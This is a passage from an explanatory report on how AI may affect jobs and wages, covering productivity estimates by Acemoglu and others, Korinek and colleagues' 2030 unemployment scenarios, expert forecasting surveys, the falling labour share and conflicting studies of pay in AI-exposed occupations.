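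The relevant rate is the share of workers who leave the occupation each year, not the share who leave their employer. A call centre may lose a third of its staff every year, but many of them move to other call centres, which they can't do if none are hiring. The rate also falls when other jobs are scarce. If it drops from 10 to 6 percent, a two-year hiring freeze shrinks the occupation by only 12 percent, and layoffs begin sooner.

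Losses also fall unevenly across employers. Suppose the 1,000 people work for ten firms of equal size, and demand for their work falls by 10 percent in a year. If two of the firms take the whole loss, they have to cut 100 posts between them. Only 20 of their 200 people would leave anyway, so they lay off 80. The other eight firms lose 80 people to normal turnover and need to replace them. If the loss had been spread evenly, turnover would have covered it without layoffs. Instead, the 80 people laid off have to find the 80 vacancies at the other firms.

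### What could speed it up

An AI agent that firms could use without reorganising would remove the slowest stage of adoption. It would take instructions by email, use the same software as everyone else and ask when something was unclear, so a manager could assign it work as they would to a new colleague. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring this ability because it gives the AI the same brief and files that the freelancer received. The success rate of 15.8 percent is far too low for a client to hand over a commission without checking the result, but it is up from 2.5 percent less than a year earlier. Freelancers would probably be affected first, since a client can replace them without giving notice or redesigning anything. Because so many firms rent the same few models, one release could make the same task automatable at thousands of firms in the same week.

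A recession could turn a slow decline in jobs into a sudden one even if AI stopped improving. Firms that have put off unpopular changes make them when sales fall, and they often don't refill the old posts afterwards. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all the American jobs lost in routine occupations from the mid-1980s onwards disappeared during recessions or close to them. Fewer people also leave on their own in a recession, so the same cut requires more layoffs. If an occupation of 1,000 has to shrink by 200 in a year, employers have to lay off 100 people when 10 percent leave on their own, but 140 when only 6 percent do. A recession could also slow adoption, because firms short of money spend less on new software, but they could still use the tools they already have.

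Competition from new firms is the third reason the decline may not be gradual. A bookkeeping company founded in 2026 has no old process to rearrange and no staff to retrain. If ten people and a set of AI agents can serve clients who used to need a hundred bookkeepers, older firms lose those clients whether or not they adopt AI themselves. Without that revenue, they can't keep paying their staff until enough of them resign. Licences, long contracts and clients' trust in a familiar firm slow this down, and most new companies stay small or fail. New firms are likely to displace older ones first where customers can switch easily and mistakes do little harm, as in translation, advertising copy and simple web design.

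## Models and forecasts of job loss to 2030 and after

How many people lose work depends on how employers use AI and how fast it spreads, and economists have built models that combine the two. Their estimates of how much AI will raise productivity differ by a factor of ten or more. The lowest of the well-known estimates comes from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics and developed the framework of displacement and new tasks with Pascual Restrepo.

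### Acemoglu's arithmetic

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He used a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task makes up 1 percent of the economy's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.1 percent. Across the whole economy, this gives

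productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the numbers he put in:

- Tasks exposed to AI make up 20 percent of GDP, and employers would find AI profitable for 23 percent of them. The share of tasks affected is therefore 4.6 percent.
- AI cuts the labour cost of a task by 27 percent, and labour makes up 53.5 percent of the total cost. The average cost saving is therefore 14.4 percent.

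Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu prefers a figure of about 0.55 percent, because the early experiments tested AI on easy tasks and he expects it to save less on hard ones. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he still gave that figure in June 2026. He expects GDP to rise by 1 to 1.5 percent, and says huge gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any work a person can.

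Some of the inputs are out of date, especially the 23 percent figure. It comes from a study of when a firm would save money by building its own computer vision system for a job such as checking ingredients in a bakery. Most firms now rent a general model instead of developing one for each task. The 20 percent figure comes from the 2023 exposure ratings, which predate today's AI agents.

Later evidence has supported Acemoglu's 27 percent figure better. The figure averages two early experiments, one with call-centre staff and one with people writing documents. Korinek and colleagues reviewed later field trials and results from firms that use AI heavily, and estimated productivity gains of 35 to 57 percent per task. A worker who is 35 percent more productive needs 26 percent less time, so the bottom of that range nearly matches Acemoglu's figure. Estimates from conversations with Claude are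 much higher and imply that tasks take about a fifth of the usual time, but they leave out the time people spend checking the result.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, small changes to each one can make a large difference to the result. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used 60 percent for exposed tasks, 50 percent for the profitable share, 40 percent for the saving and 57 percent for labour's share of costs. Their result is 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's, although none of their inputs is more than three times as large as his. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also builds on Acemoglu's framework and projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035.

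*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a far larger gain of about 20 percent by multiplying 19.9 percent of tasks by a 175 percent productivity gain and a labour share of 57 percent. This is an overstatement because the formula requires the cost saving, and someone who becomes 175 percent more productive saves 64 percent of the time. Correcting this gives about 7 percent. The calculation also ignores whether using AI is profitable, and restoring Acemoglu's 23 percent would reduce the corrected figure to 1.7 percent.

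None of these figures forecasts job loss, because the formula gives the same result whether AI replaces a worker or helps one, as long as the cost falls by the same amount. Even Acemoglu's low estimate is consistent with a lot of displacement. If the affected 4.6 percent of tasks took up 4.6 percent of working time and AI automated all of them, it would be doing the work of almost 8 million of America's 170 million jobs. Spread over ten years, that is well within normal turnover, though it would still matter to the workers affected.

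### How the 2026 scenarios work

Korinek and colleagues set out to model employment as well as output. They present three scenarios for 2030 based on different assumptions about AI, but don't attach probabilities to the scenarios.

In their model, the cheaper of a worker or capital (machines, software and computing power) performs each instance of a task. The elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5, so when a task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to others, people buy only about 5 percent more of it, and employers need fewer workers to do it.

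One model divides workers into two groups and assumes that AI affects only the first. That group, 62.4 percent of workers, holds cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work). The second group includes everyone else, such as builders, cleaners and cooks. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, some people have to move from the first group to the second.

The amount of movement depends on how much work AI does and how it does it. To a first approximation, employment in the other occupations has to grow by

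x × [(1 − ρ)ψ + (1 − σ)(1 − ψ)a]

where x is the share of all human work done with AI, ψ is the share of that which AI automates, ρ is the number of new tasks for each automated one, σ is the elasticity of 0.5, and a is the productivity gain in logarithms. The first term in the brackets is automated work that new tasks don't replace. The second is time that AI saves for workers who keep their tasks, less the extra work that lower prices bring in.

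In the substantial scenario, x is 0.12, ψ is 0.75, ρ is 0.25 and a is 0.45. The result is 0.12 × (0.5625 + 0.056), or about 7.4 percent. The same number of people is about 4.5 percent of the cognitive workforce, because that group is larger.

Two kinds of friction slow workers' move into growing occupations. A laid-off analyst who looks for work as an electrician is much less likely to be hired than one who looks for another analyst job, and employers in growing occupations don't advertise all the posts they need at once. Pay also adjusts slowly. Each year, wages for cognitive work move only halfway from their current level to the level at which employers would keep everyone on. Until wages reach that level, employers have more staff than they want at the going wage, and they lay people off if too few quit.

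| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
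| Effectiveness of a job search in the other group, compared with one's own | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of missing posts that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The starting point for all three is mid-2026, when Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14 percent of tasks and did 10 percent of their instances, or 1.4 percent of all work. These are the results at the start of 2030:

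| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
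| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The overall unemployment rate is 11.9 percent, higher than the peak of just under 10 percent that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In a labour force of about 170 million, that means roughly 14 million more unemployed people than normal. GDP is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers receive 45.2 percent of it instead of 60 percent, so their total earnings are almost the same as they would have been. Within that total, cognitive workers lose about as much as other workers gain.

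The three scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so the weak effects in the employment data to date are compatible with all of them, including the extreme one.

### What drives unemployment in the model

Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from the amount of work that AI takes over. The formula above implies that the other occupations have to grow by 1.3 percent in the modest scenario and 28 percent in the extreme one. But AI's ability and adoption explain only part of the amount of work it takes over. If AI did 30 percent of all work with the extreme scenario's productivity gain, but automated only half of that work and created one new task for every two it automated, the other occupations would have to grow by 13.5 percent. Whether firms use AI to replace people or to help them therefore matters about as much as doubling the amount of AI they use.

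A survey of 10,980 American adults that Korinek and colleagues ran in August 2026 illustrates the same point. The typical respondent expected AI to be able to do nearly as much by 2030 as the extreme scenario assumes. But respondents expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do, and to keep working alongside it about half the time. When the researchers ran these answers through the model, the median unemployment rate was 4.6 percent, the same as in the substantial scenario.

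Wages decide whether the same disruption shows up as unemployment or as lower pay. The extreme scenario looks very different when wages adjust at other speeds:

| How fast cognitive wages adjust | Cognitive wage compared with no AI | Cognitive unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half the gap each year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% |

In the first row, nearly everyone keeps an office job but earns little more than half what they would have without AI. An unemployment rate of 2.6 percent would then not mean that workers were doing well. Economists don't agree on how fast wages adjust. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay, which suggests slow adjustment, but people who change jobs often accept much less.

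The difficulty of changing occupation also raises unemployment, but the published results don't show by how much, because the robustness checks vary the speed of wage adjustment and the supply of capital but not the job-search assumptions. Those assumptions are also the least certain, since AI hasn't yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure how they fare.

The supply of capital mainly affects pay. If firms can easily build more data centres and chips, computing stays cheap and workers keep more of the gain. In the extreme scenario, the average wage would be 30 percent higher than without AI if capital were unlimited at today's return, but 9 percent lower if the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly as the researchers assume.

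### What the model leaves out

The model can't produce a slump in demand because it leaves out the effect of laid-off workers spending less. If a laid-off analyst stops eating out, for example, a restaurant that might have hired her may cut its own staff. The 11.9 percent figure is therefore probably too low for a shock as large as the extreme scenario's, although the Federal Reserve could offset some of the slump by cutting interest rates. The model also leaves out the extra spending on data centre construction, which supports employment while it lasts.

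The model also leaves out robots. This is a fair simplification up to 2030, because robots can rarely compete with people on cost, and it is the main reason Korinek and colleagues go no further than that year. In the extreme scenario, displaced office workers can eventually move into physical and personal work, where pay is a third higher than it would otherwise have been. If robots became cheap, those occupations would shrink too.

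In every scenario, governments do nothing, which is implausible with unemployment at 12 percent. In March 2020, Congress expanded unemployment benefits within weeks of the first pandemic closures. A government could also slow adoption through licensing rules or restrictions on layoffs, so it isn't obvious whether this omission makes the estimates too high or too low.

The model's most serious omission may be the differences among workers. It puts all cognitive workers, including nurses, doctors, teachers and data entry keyers, in one group with one wage. If a quarter of the group worked in jobs like nursing, medicine and teaching and kept them, a 21.5 percent fall in the whole group's employment would mean a fall of almost 29 percent among the rest.

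According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for general readers, some economists who reviewed the work saw the extreme scenario as little more than a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Several argued that AI could speed up technological progress far more than the model allows. In the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, partly because AI's effect on research doesn't feed back into AI itself. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on that feedback. If AI could do all white-collar work before 2028, as that group thinks quite possible, the extreme scenario would not be an upper limit.

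Other reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all. They must shrink if the elasticity is 0.5, but published estimates range from below 1 to above it, and above 1, workers whom AI helps would gain jobs. Even so, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1.5 in the substantial scenario would only reduce the required growth of other occupations from 7.4 to 6.1 percent, because most of that growth results from automated tasks. Exposed occupations would still shrink unless firms automated much less or created far more new tasks.

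### What experts and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of how people expected AI to affect the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it was completed by 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 401 members of the public, and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

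Respondents gave their forecasts for the United States, then gave them again for three levels of AI ability in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

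AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

The researchers measured job loss mainly by the participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62 percent in February 2026. The table gives each group's median forecasts, first overall and then assuming rapid AI progress.

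| Group | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation in 2050, rapid | Annual GDP growth 2045–49, overall | Annual GDP growth 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 60.0% | 54.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

A fall from 62 to 55 percent would put labour force participation at its lowest since at least the 1960s, but AI would cause only part of the drop. Economists expect the rate to fall to 59.2 percent even if AI progress is slow, mainly because the population is ageing. The remaining 4.2 percentage points represent roughly 11 million of about 270 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. This figure excludes people who have lost a job and are still looking for another, since they count as participating.

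The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists were. When the researchers combined the economists' individual ranges for the rapid scenario, they found about a one-in-seven chance that labour force participation would be below 45 percent in 2050. At today's population, that would mean at least 46 million fewer people in the labour force.

Economists forecast much less growth from rapid AI progress than the modellers do. If AI outperforms people at most tasks from 2030 on, they expect growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where AI does 12 percent of all work, growth is 5.4 percent by 2030. The economists most often attributed their caution to the slow spread of earlier technologies, such as electricity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

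The economists also disagree with the modellers about who would lose work. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median economist expects white-collar jobs to stay at about 20 percent of the labour force in 2050, while skilled trades and industrial jobs fall from 13 to 8 percent. In the model, trades gain workers and office jobs lose them. This is partly because the scenario includes capable robots and the model has none. But the economists' forecasts for particular occupations up to 2030 also showed no relationship with the 2023 exposure ratings. Either they don't believe that exposure leads to job loss, or they expect other forces to outweigh its effect.

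### Where the disagreement lies

Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mostly because the experts expected different outcomes within the same scenario for AI progress, and less because they disagreed about how likely each scenario was. This counts against the argument they were testing, made by the economist Tom Cunningham in 2025, that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

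Suppose two hypothetical economists both give rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance and both expect participation of 59 percent without it. With rapid progress, one expects 60 percent and the other 48 percent. Their overall forecasts are therefore 59.1 and 57.5 percent. News about AI's abilities would not settle their disagreement. If AI turned out to be very capable, their forecasts would move further apart, to 60 and 48 percent.

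This makes the survey's age less of a problem. The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the same economists might now put the chance of rapid progress above 14 percent. But if their views about its consequences hadn't changed, even being certain of rapid progress would lower the median forecast only from 58.3 to 55 percent.

The sample is a better reason for caution, because only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference, but it can't correct for a greater interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

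### The official projection and Amodei's warning

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Employment Projections*, 2026) projects that American employment will grow 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. It grew 10.9 percent over the previous decade.

The bureau's employment projection mostly reflects how many people will be available to work, because its long-term method assumes an economy close to full employment in the final year. The slowdown is therefore not an estimate of jobs lost to AI. Growth of 3.5 percent over ten years is about 0.34 percent a year, almost the same as the 0.33 percent at which Korinek and colleagues expect the labour force to grow with or without AI. Projected employment would be much the same whether AI displaced a hundred thousand people or ten million, provided they all found other jobs by 2035.

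The projections for groups of occupations are more informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 4.0 percent and sales jobs by 1.4 percent, while healthcare support jobs grow by 13.3 percent. It also expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3 percent, partly because companies will want AI systems and people to advise on them. Computer occupations have some of the highest exposure scores, so the bureau evidently expects demand for their work to grow faster than AI reduces the labour needed to do it. The 4.0 percent fall in office jobs over a decade is also slow compared with the substantial scenario, in which the whole cognitive group, including nurses and engineers, would shrink by that much in under four years.

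Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The extreme scenario's 11.9 percent is within that range, but the substantial scenario's 4.6 percent is well below it. Amodei's warning therefore requires something like the extreme scenario's assumptions, including almost complete automation of the work AI affects and no new tasks for people.

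With unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, the lower end of Amodei's range would require about 10 million more unemployed people by mid-2030. Employment data show no sign of a rise that large yet, but they wouldn't yet show one even in the extreme scenario. Amodei has a commercial interest in promoting Claude's capabilities, although warning of mass unemployment also invites regulation.

### How past forecasts fared

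Forecasters have often underestimated what AI would be able to do. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that score in July 2025.

Predictions of job loss, by contrast, have tended to be too high. Hinton's was for radiologists, and most of the jobs that Blinder and others rated as easy to move abroad kept growing. The two kinds of error are compatible if the main difficulty is predicting how AI's abilities will affect employment, which is also what the experts in the 2026 survey disagreed about most.

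This record gives some reason to expect that AI's abilities will exceed the experts' median forecast and that job losses will be smaller than those abilities seem to imply. But it is limited evidence, because in the earlier cases people still had to do part of the work, such as taking responsibility for a scan. Forecasters have no record for a technology that leaves people with no part of the work to do.

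### If AI could do all work

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled that case in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. In their model, the effect on wages depends on whether there is a limit to how complex tasks can be.

If there are always more complex tasks that only people can do, wages can rise forever, because machines make everything else cheap and plentiful while human work remains the scarce input. Total pay equals output multiplied by the labour share, so it can grow even when that share falls sharply. For example, if output rises from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share falls from 60 to 10 percent, total pay rises from 60 to 100.

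If the tasks people can do have an upper limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse. No employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Suppose a machine that replaces one office worker costs $50,000, and its owner needs 11.5 percent of that each year, the rate Korinek and colleagues use, to cover wear and a normal return. The machine then costs $5,750 a year, and the worker's salary can't stay above that for long. If the machine's price falls to $10,000, the ceiling on the salary falls to $1,150. Once machines can do all the work people can, better technology lowers wages instead of raising them as it did before.

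Wages can also fall before machines can do the most complex tasks. When automation moves faster than investment in new capital, displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, which lowers the pay for them. If investment catches up, wages recover. Workers fare worse when something that can't be manufactured, such as land, is scarce, because its owners take a growing share of the gains.

Some economists reply that people would still have work because of comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at everything, computing power would be limited, so it would be most profitable to use AI where its lead was greatest and leave the rest to people. This is correct about employment but doesn't guarantee a living wage. In the example above, a person could work full time and earn $1,150 a year. Unemployment might be low even if hardly anyone could live on their earnings.

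The better objection is that machines may never be able to do all work, because customers sometimes want a person. People still watch humans play chess, although computers have beaten them since the 1990s, and many dying patients would probably refuse a machine's company. Such preferences create tasks that no improvement in AI can remove. Whether these tasks could support wages for 170 million workers depends on what share of their income people would spend on one another's company, care and performances once everything else was cheap.

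## How the gains divide between wages and capital

Well before AI can do all work, it could make a country much richer while leaving most workers little better off. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60 percent of it. If AI raises output by 10 percent and lowers the labour share to 55 percent, workers' total income rises only from 60 to 60.5, while capital income rises from 40 to 49.5.

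| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Total wages | 60 | 60.5 | +0.8% |
| Income from capital | 40 | 49.5 | +24% |

Owners of capital get 9.5 of the extra 10. If output had risen by less than 9.1 percent, total wages would have fallen.

AI can also change income gaps between exposed and unexposed occupations, between people who do the same job, and between countries that own AI companies and countries that buy from them. Some gaps can narrow while others widen. If AI lowered lawyers' pay but didn't affect cleaners' pay, workers' earnings would become more equal, while law firm owners took a larger share of their firms' income.

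### What decides the split

When software takes over a task, the employer pays for software and computing instead of wages. Korinek and colleagues point out that the task's whole wage bill moves to capital, however small the saving. Suppose a clerk earns $30 for checking a file. If AI does it for $28, workers lose $30 of pay and the economy gains only $2. If AI does it for $5, workers still lose $30, but the economy gains $25, which someone can spend on things that people make.

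Who gets the $25 depends on the price AI companies charge for the service. If several compete, the price falls towards $5 and the buyers keep the saving. A company without rivals could charge $29 and keep nearly all of the saving itself. Korinek and colleagues assume competitive markets, so workers would gain less than in their scenarios if a few AI companies could keep prices well above cost.

The split also depends on how quickly firms can add capital. AI needs chips, data centres and electricity, and while these are scarce, their owners can charge more. In the model, each 1 percent rise in the cost of renting capital lowers wages by about two-thirds of a percent. In the substantial scenario for 2030, the average wage would be 5.5 percent higher than without AI if the cost of renting capital stayed the same. That cost rises by 4.6 percent, however, which reduces the wage gain to about 2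 percent.

That result assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental cost. By the researchers' approximate formula, if it grew by less than about 1.3 percent, the average wage would fall in the same scenario, though output would still rise. In standard models, investors keep adding capital in the long run until its return is back to normal, and the productivity gains then go to wages. But that can take decades, and it won't happen if machines can eventually do everything people do.

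### The falling labour share and who owns capital

The US labour share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, and at that share workers would receive 21 percent more from the same output. The St. Louis Fed's FRED data series *Business Sector* (2026) shows that the share fell about 0.7 percent further in the third quarter, an annual rate of 2.9 percent.

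Workers' share of national income includes benefits as well as wages, according to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), but it doesn't show why the split changed. The decline began decades before language models, and GDN Online attributes it partly to weaker unions and globalisation. AI could also lower the share without replacing anyone, because a chip maker that earns huge profits from data centres adds far more to capital income than to wages.

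Owners of capital can't spend all of their extra income, because they have to use some of it to replace equipment that wears out. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, replacement takes $5 of every $11.50 that capital earns. The proportion is probably higher for AI chips, which become obsolete faster than buildings.

If everyone owned the same amount of capital, a fall in the labour share would matter much less. About 58 percent of American families owned shares in 2022, including through retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, but most of them own little. The Federal Reserve's wealth data show that the richest tenth of households hold close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares and mutual funds, and the poorest half hold about 1 percent. These figures leave out workplace pensions, which are spread somewhat more evenly. If the extra 9.5 in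 the opening example all went to shareholders in these proportions, the poorest half would get about 0.1, before any taxes and transfers.

A modest portfolio does little to offset lower pay. Someone who earns $60,000 and takes a 5 percent pay cut loses $3,000 a year. With $20,000 in a retirement account, they would need an extra return of 15 percentage points every year to make up the loss.

### Pay in exposed occupations

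Studies of wages since 2022 conflict. The most widely reported estimate of a fall comes from Edlich and Slok of Apollo, who estimated in July 2026 that real wages in heavily exposed occupations had fallen by 6.7 percent relative to other occupations since ChatGPT's release. They put the lost income at $28 billion a year.

The estimate is fragile. Only 11 occupations count as heavily exposed, which means scoring at least 0.5 on Anthropic's usage measure. The gap shrinks to 1.9 percent with a cut-off of 0.4 and to 1.7 percent with a cut-off of 0.6, and the latter could be due to chance. The group with the highest exposure had the smallest fall, although Edlich and Slok see these results as consistent with greater losses at higher exposure. Nearly half of the workers in the 11 occupations are customer service representatives, whose real pay rose by 2.6 percent according to the paper's appendix.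 The most alarming figure, a 24.3 percent relative fall for service workers, appears to rest on medical transcriptionists alone, because none of the other ten occupations belongs to a service group.

The wage data have problems too. They come from a federal survey of employers that measures pay across occupations at one point in time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the survey that it doesn't encourage using the data to study changes over time. The survey pools three years of responses, and the agency updates the older ones by assuming that pay in a detailed occupation moves with pay in a broader group. This would partly hide a sudden fall in, say, programmers' pay. In 2021 and again in 2022, the agency also changed how it estimates wages. Until then, it had sorted most employers' wage data into 12 bands instead of using exact rates. Edlich and Slok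 compare 2015–22 with 2023–25, so most of their "before" figures come from the old method.

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) used the same survey and checked the result against job advertisements and online professional profiles. It compared occupations within the same industry and covered only office-based industries such as finance and information. The table shows how much pay fell in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to one at the 10th.

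| Measure of pay | Relative change since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, federal survey, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Advertised pay, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Estimated starting pay, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Estimated starting pay, junior posts | −7.5% |
| Estimated starting pay, mid-level posts | −3.2% |
| Estimated starting pay, senior posts | No clear change |

The changes to the federal survey probably don't explain this result. By 2023 the survey no longer used any of the banded data, but the wage gap became statistically significant only in 2024. Advertised pay, which doesn't depend on the survey, fell more.

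Azar and colleagues found no detectable fall in employment, but workers in the more exposed jobs moved to new employers much less often. They also became less likely to quit over low pay, which suggests that they had fewer good alternatives. When workers have fewer alternatives, their employer can keep more of the savings from AI, even if it replaces no one.

Other studies found no such losses. The Dallas Fed compared 205 occupations and found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since autumn 2022. Average weekly pay rose by 16.7 percent in computer systems design, compared with 7.5 percent nationwide. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues) linked tax records to surveys of firms' AI use and found that exposed workers gained on average relative to others, particularly in occupations where firms developed AI in-house. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work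 tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) found slightly higher wages in more exposed jobs, but mainly because well-paid, educated workers use AI more, so the result doesn't show that AI raised their pay.

Some of the disagreement may come from changes in who holds the jobs. Suppose a team has three juniors on $60,000 and seven seniors on $100,000, so average pay is $88,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises 8 percent to $95,000, although nobody got a raise. The fall in junior hiring could make wage growth in computer jobs look stronger than it is. Tracking starting pay avoids much of this problem, and starting pay also responds faster than the pay of existing staff.

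But the studies of starting pay also conflict. In ADP's payroll records of what firms actually paid, young hires' starting pay has no obvious link to AI exposure. The starting wages that Azar and colleagues use are partly estimates, which a data company built from job advertisements, visa applications and pay that workers report online. The evidence for lower pay in exposed jobs is therefore strongest for the wages employers advertise and much weaker for what existing staff earn.

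### Weaker and stronger workers in the same job

Early studies suggested that AI would narrow the productivity gap between colleagues. In 2023, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported that an AI assistant helped about 5,000 customer support agents solve 14 percent more problems per hour on average. The gain was 34 percent for novices and less skilled agents, and close to zero for the best ones. The assistant was trained on past conversations to suggest replies that had worked, which spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. In an experiment reported the same year, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had professionals write business documents and found that ChatGPT helped the weaker writers most.

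Newer studies don't consistently find this. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Results improved by about 15 percent at businesses that were already doing well and worsened by about 8 percent at those doing badly. Simone Daniotti and colleagues found that beginner programmers on GitHub used AI more than experienced ones, but only the experienced programmers produced measurably more with it.

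The difference probably lies in how much judgment the work requires. A customer support worker can read a suggested reply and send it. A shop owner has to tell good advice from bad, and a programmer has to notice when code that runs without errors still does the wrong thing. Today's AI agents do longer tasks that someone has to specify and check, so they may favour experienced people more than the early chatbots did.

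Even where AI narrows gaps in output, it may not raise the pay of weaker workers. The experiments left people in their existing jobs, but over time an employer whose novices perform almost as well as its experts can stop paying extra for expertise, as in Autor and Thompson's account of inventory clerks. In Azar and colleagues' data, starting pay fell most for junior posts, although AI raised juniors' output most in the call-centre experiment.

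### Countries that buy AI from abroad

When AI replaces workers in a country without its own AI companies, the country can lose their wages while the income from the replacement goes to owners abroad. Suppose an American bank pays a contractor in Manila $12,000 a year for each call-centre worker, then switches to an American AI company that offers the same service for $4,000. For each worker replaced, the bank saves $8,000 a year, the AI company takes in $4,000, and the Philippines loses the entire $12,000.

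If a Philippine bank replaced its own staff with AI at the same cost, $4,000 would go abroad but the $8,000 saving would stay in the country, as profit or lower fees. Countries that export office work therefore have more to lose than countries that do it mainly for themselves. But the bank's switch would help the Philippines only if the workers found something else useful to do.

A country can share in the profits from AI without owning an AI company. Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips that AI runs on. Norway's government invests its oil revenue in foreign shares and owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies, so it gains when American technology firms do. Poorer countries rarely have either advantage. They benefit mainly as buyers, and they benefit more if competition keeps AI cheap. Models that anyone can download and run limit what the leading companies can charge.

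### What consumers gain

Wages and profits leave out much of what people gain from using AI themselves. Someone who writes a simple will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500 is better off. But the lawyer's income falls by $500, and so does measured output until the client spends the money on something else. Korinek and colleagues assign no value to households' own use of AI because GDP mostly excludes it.

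Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure this gain by asking Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was about $98. Across 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for all of 2024, far more than AI companies earned from those users. People's answers to such questions are imprecise, and since then the number of users has grown and the models have improved.

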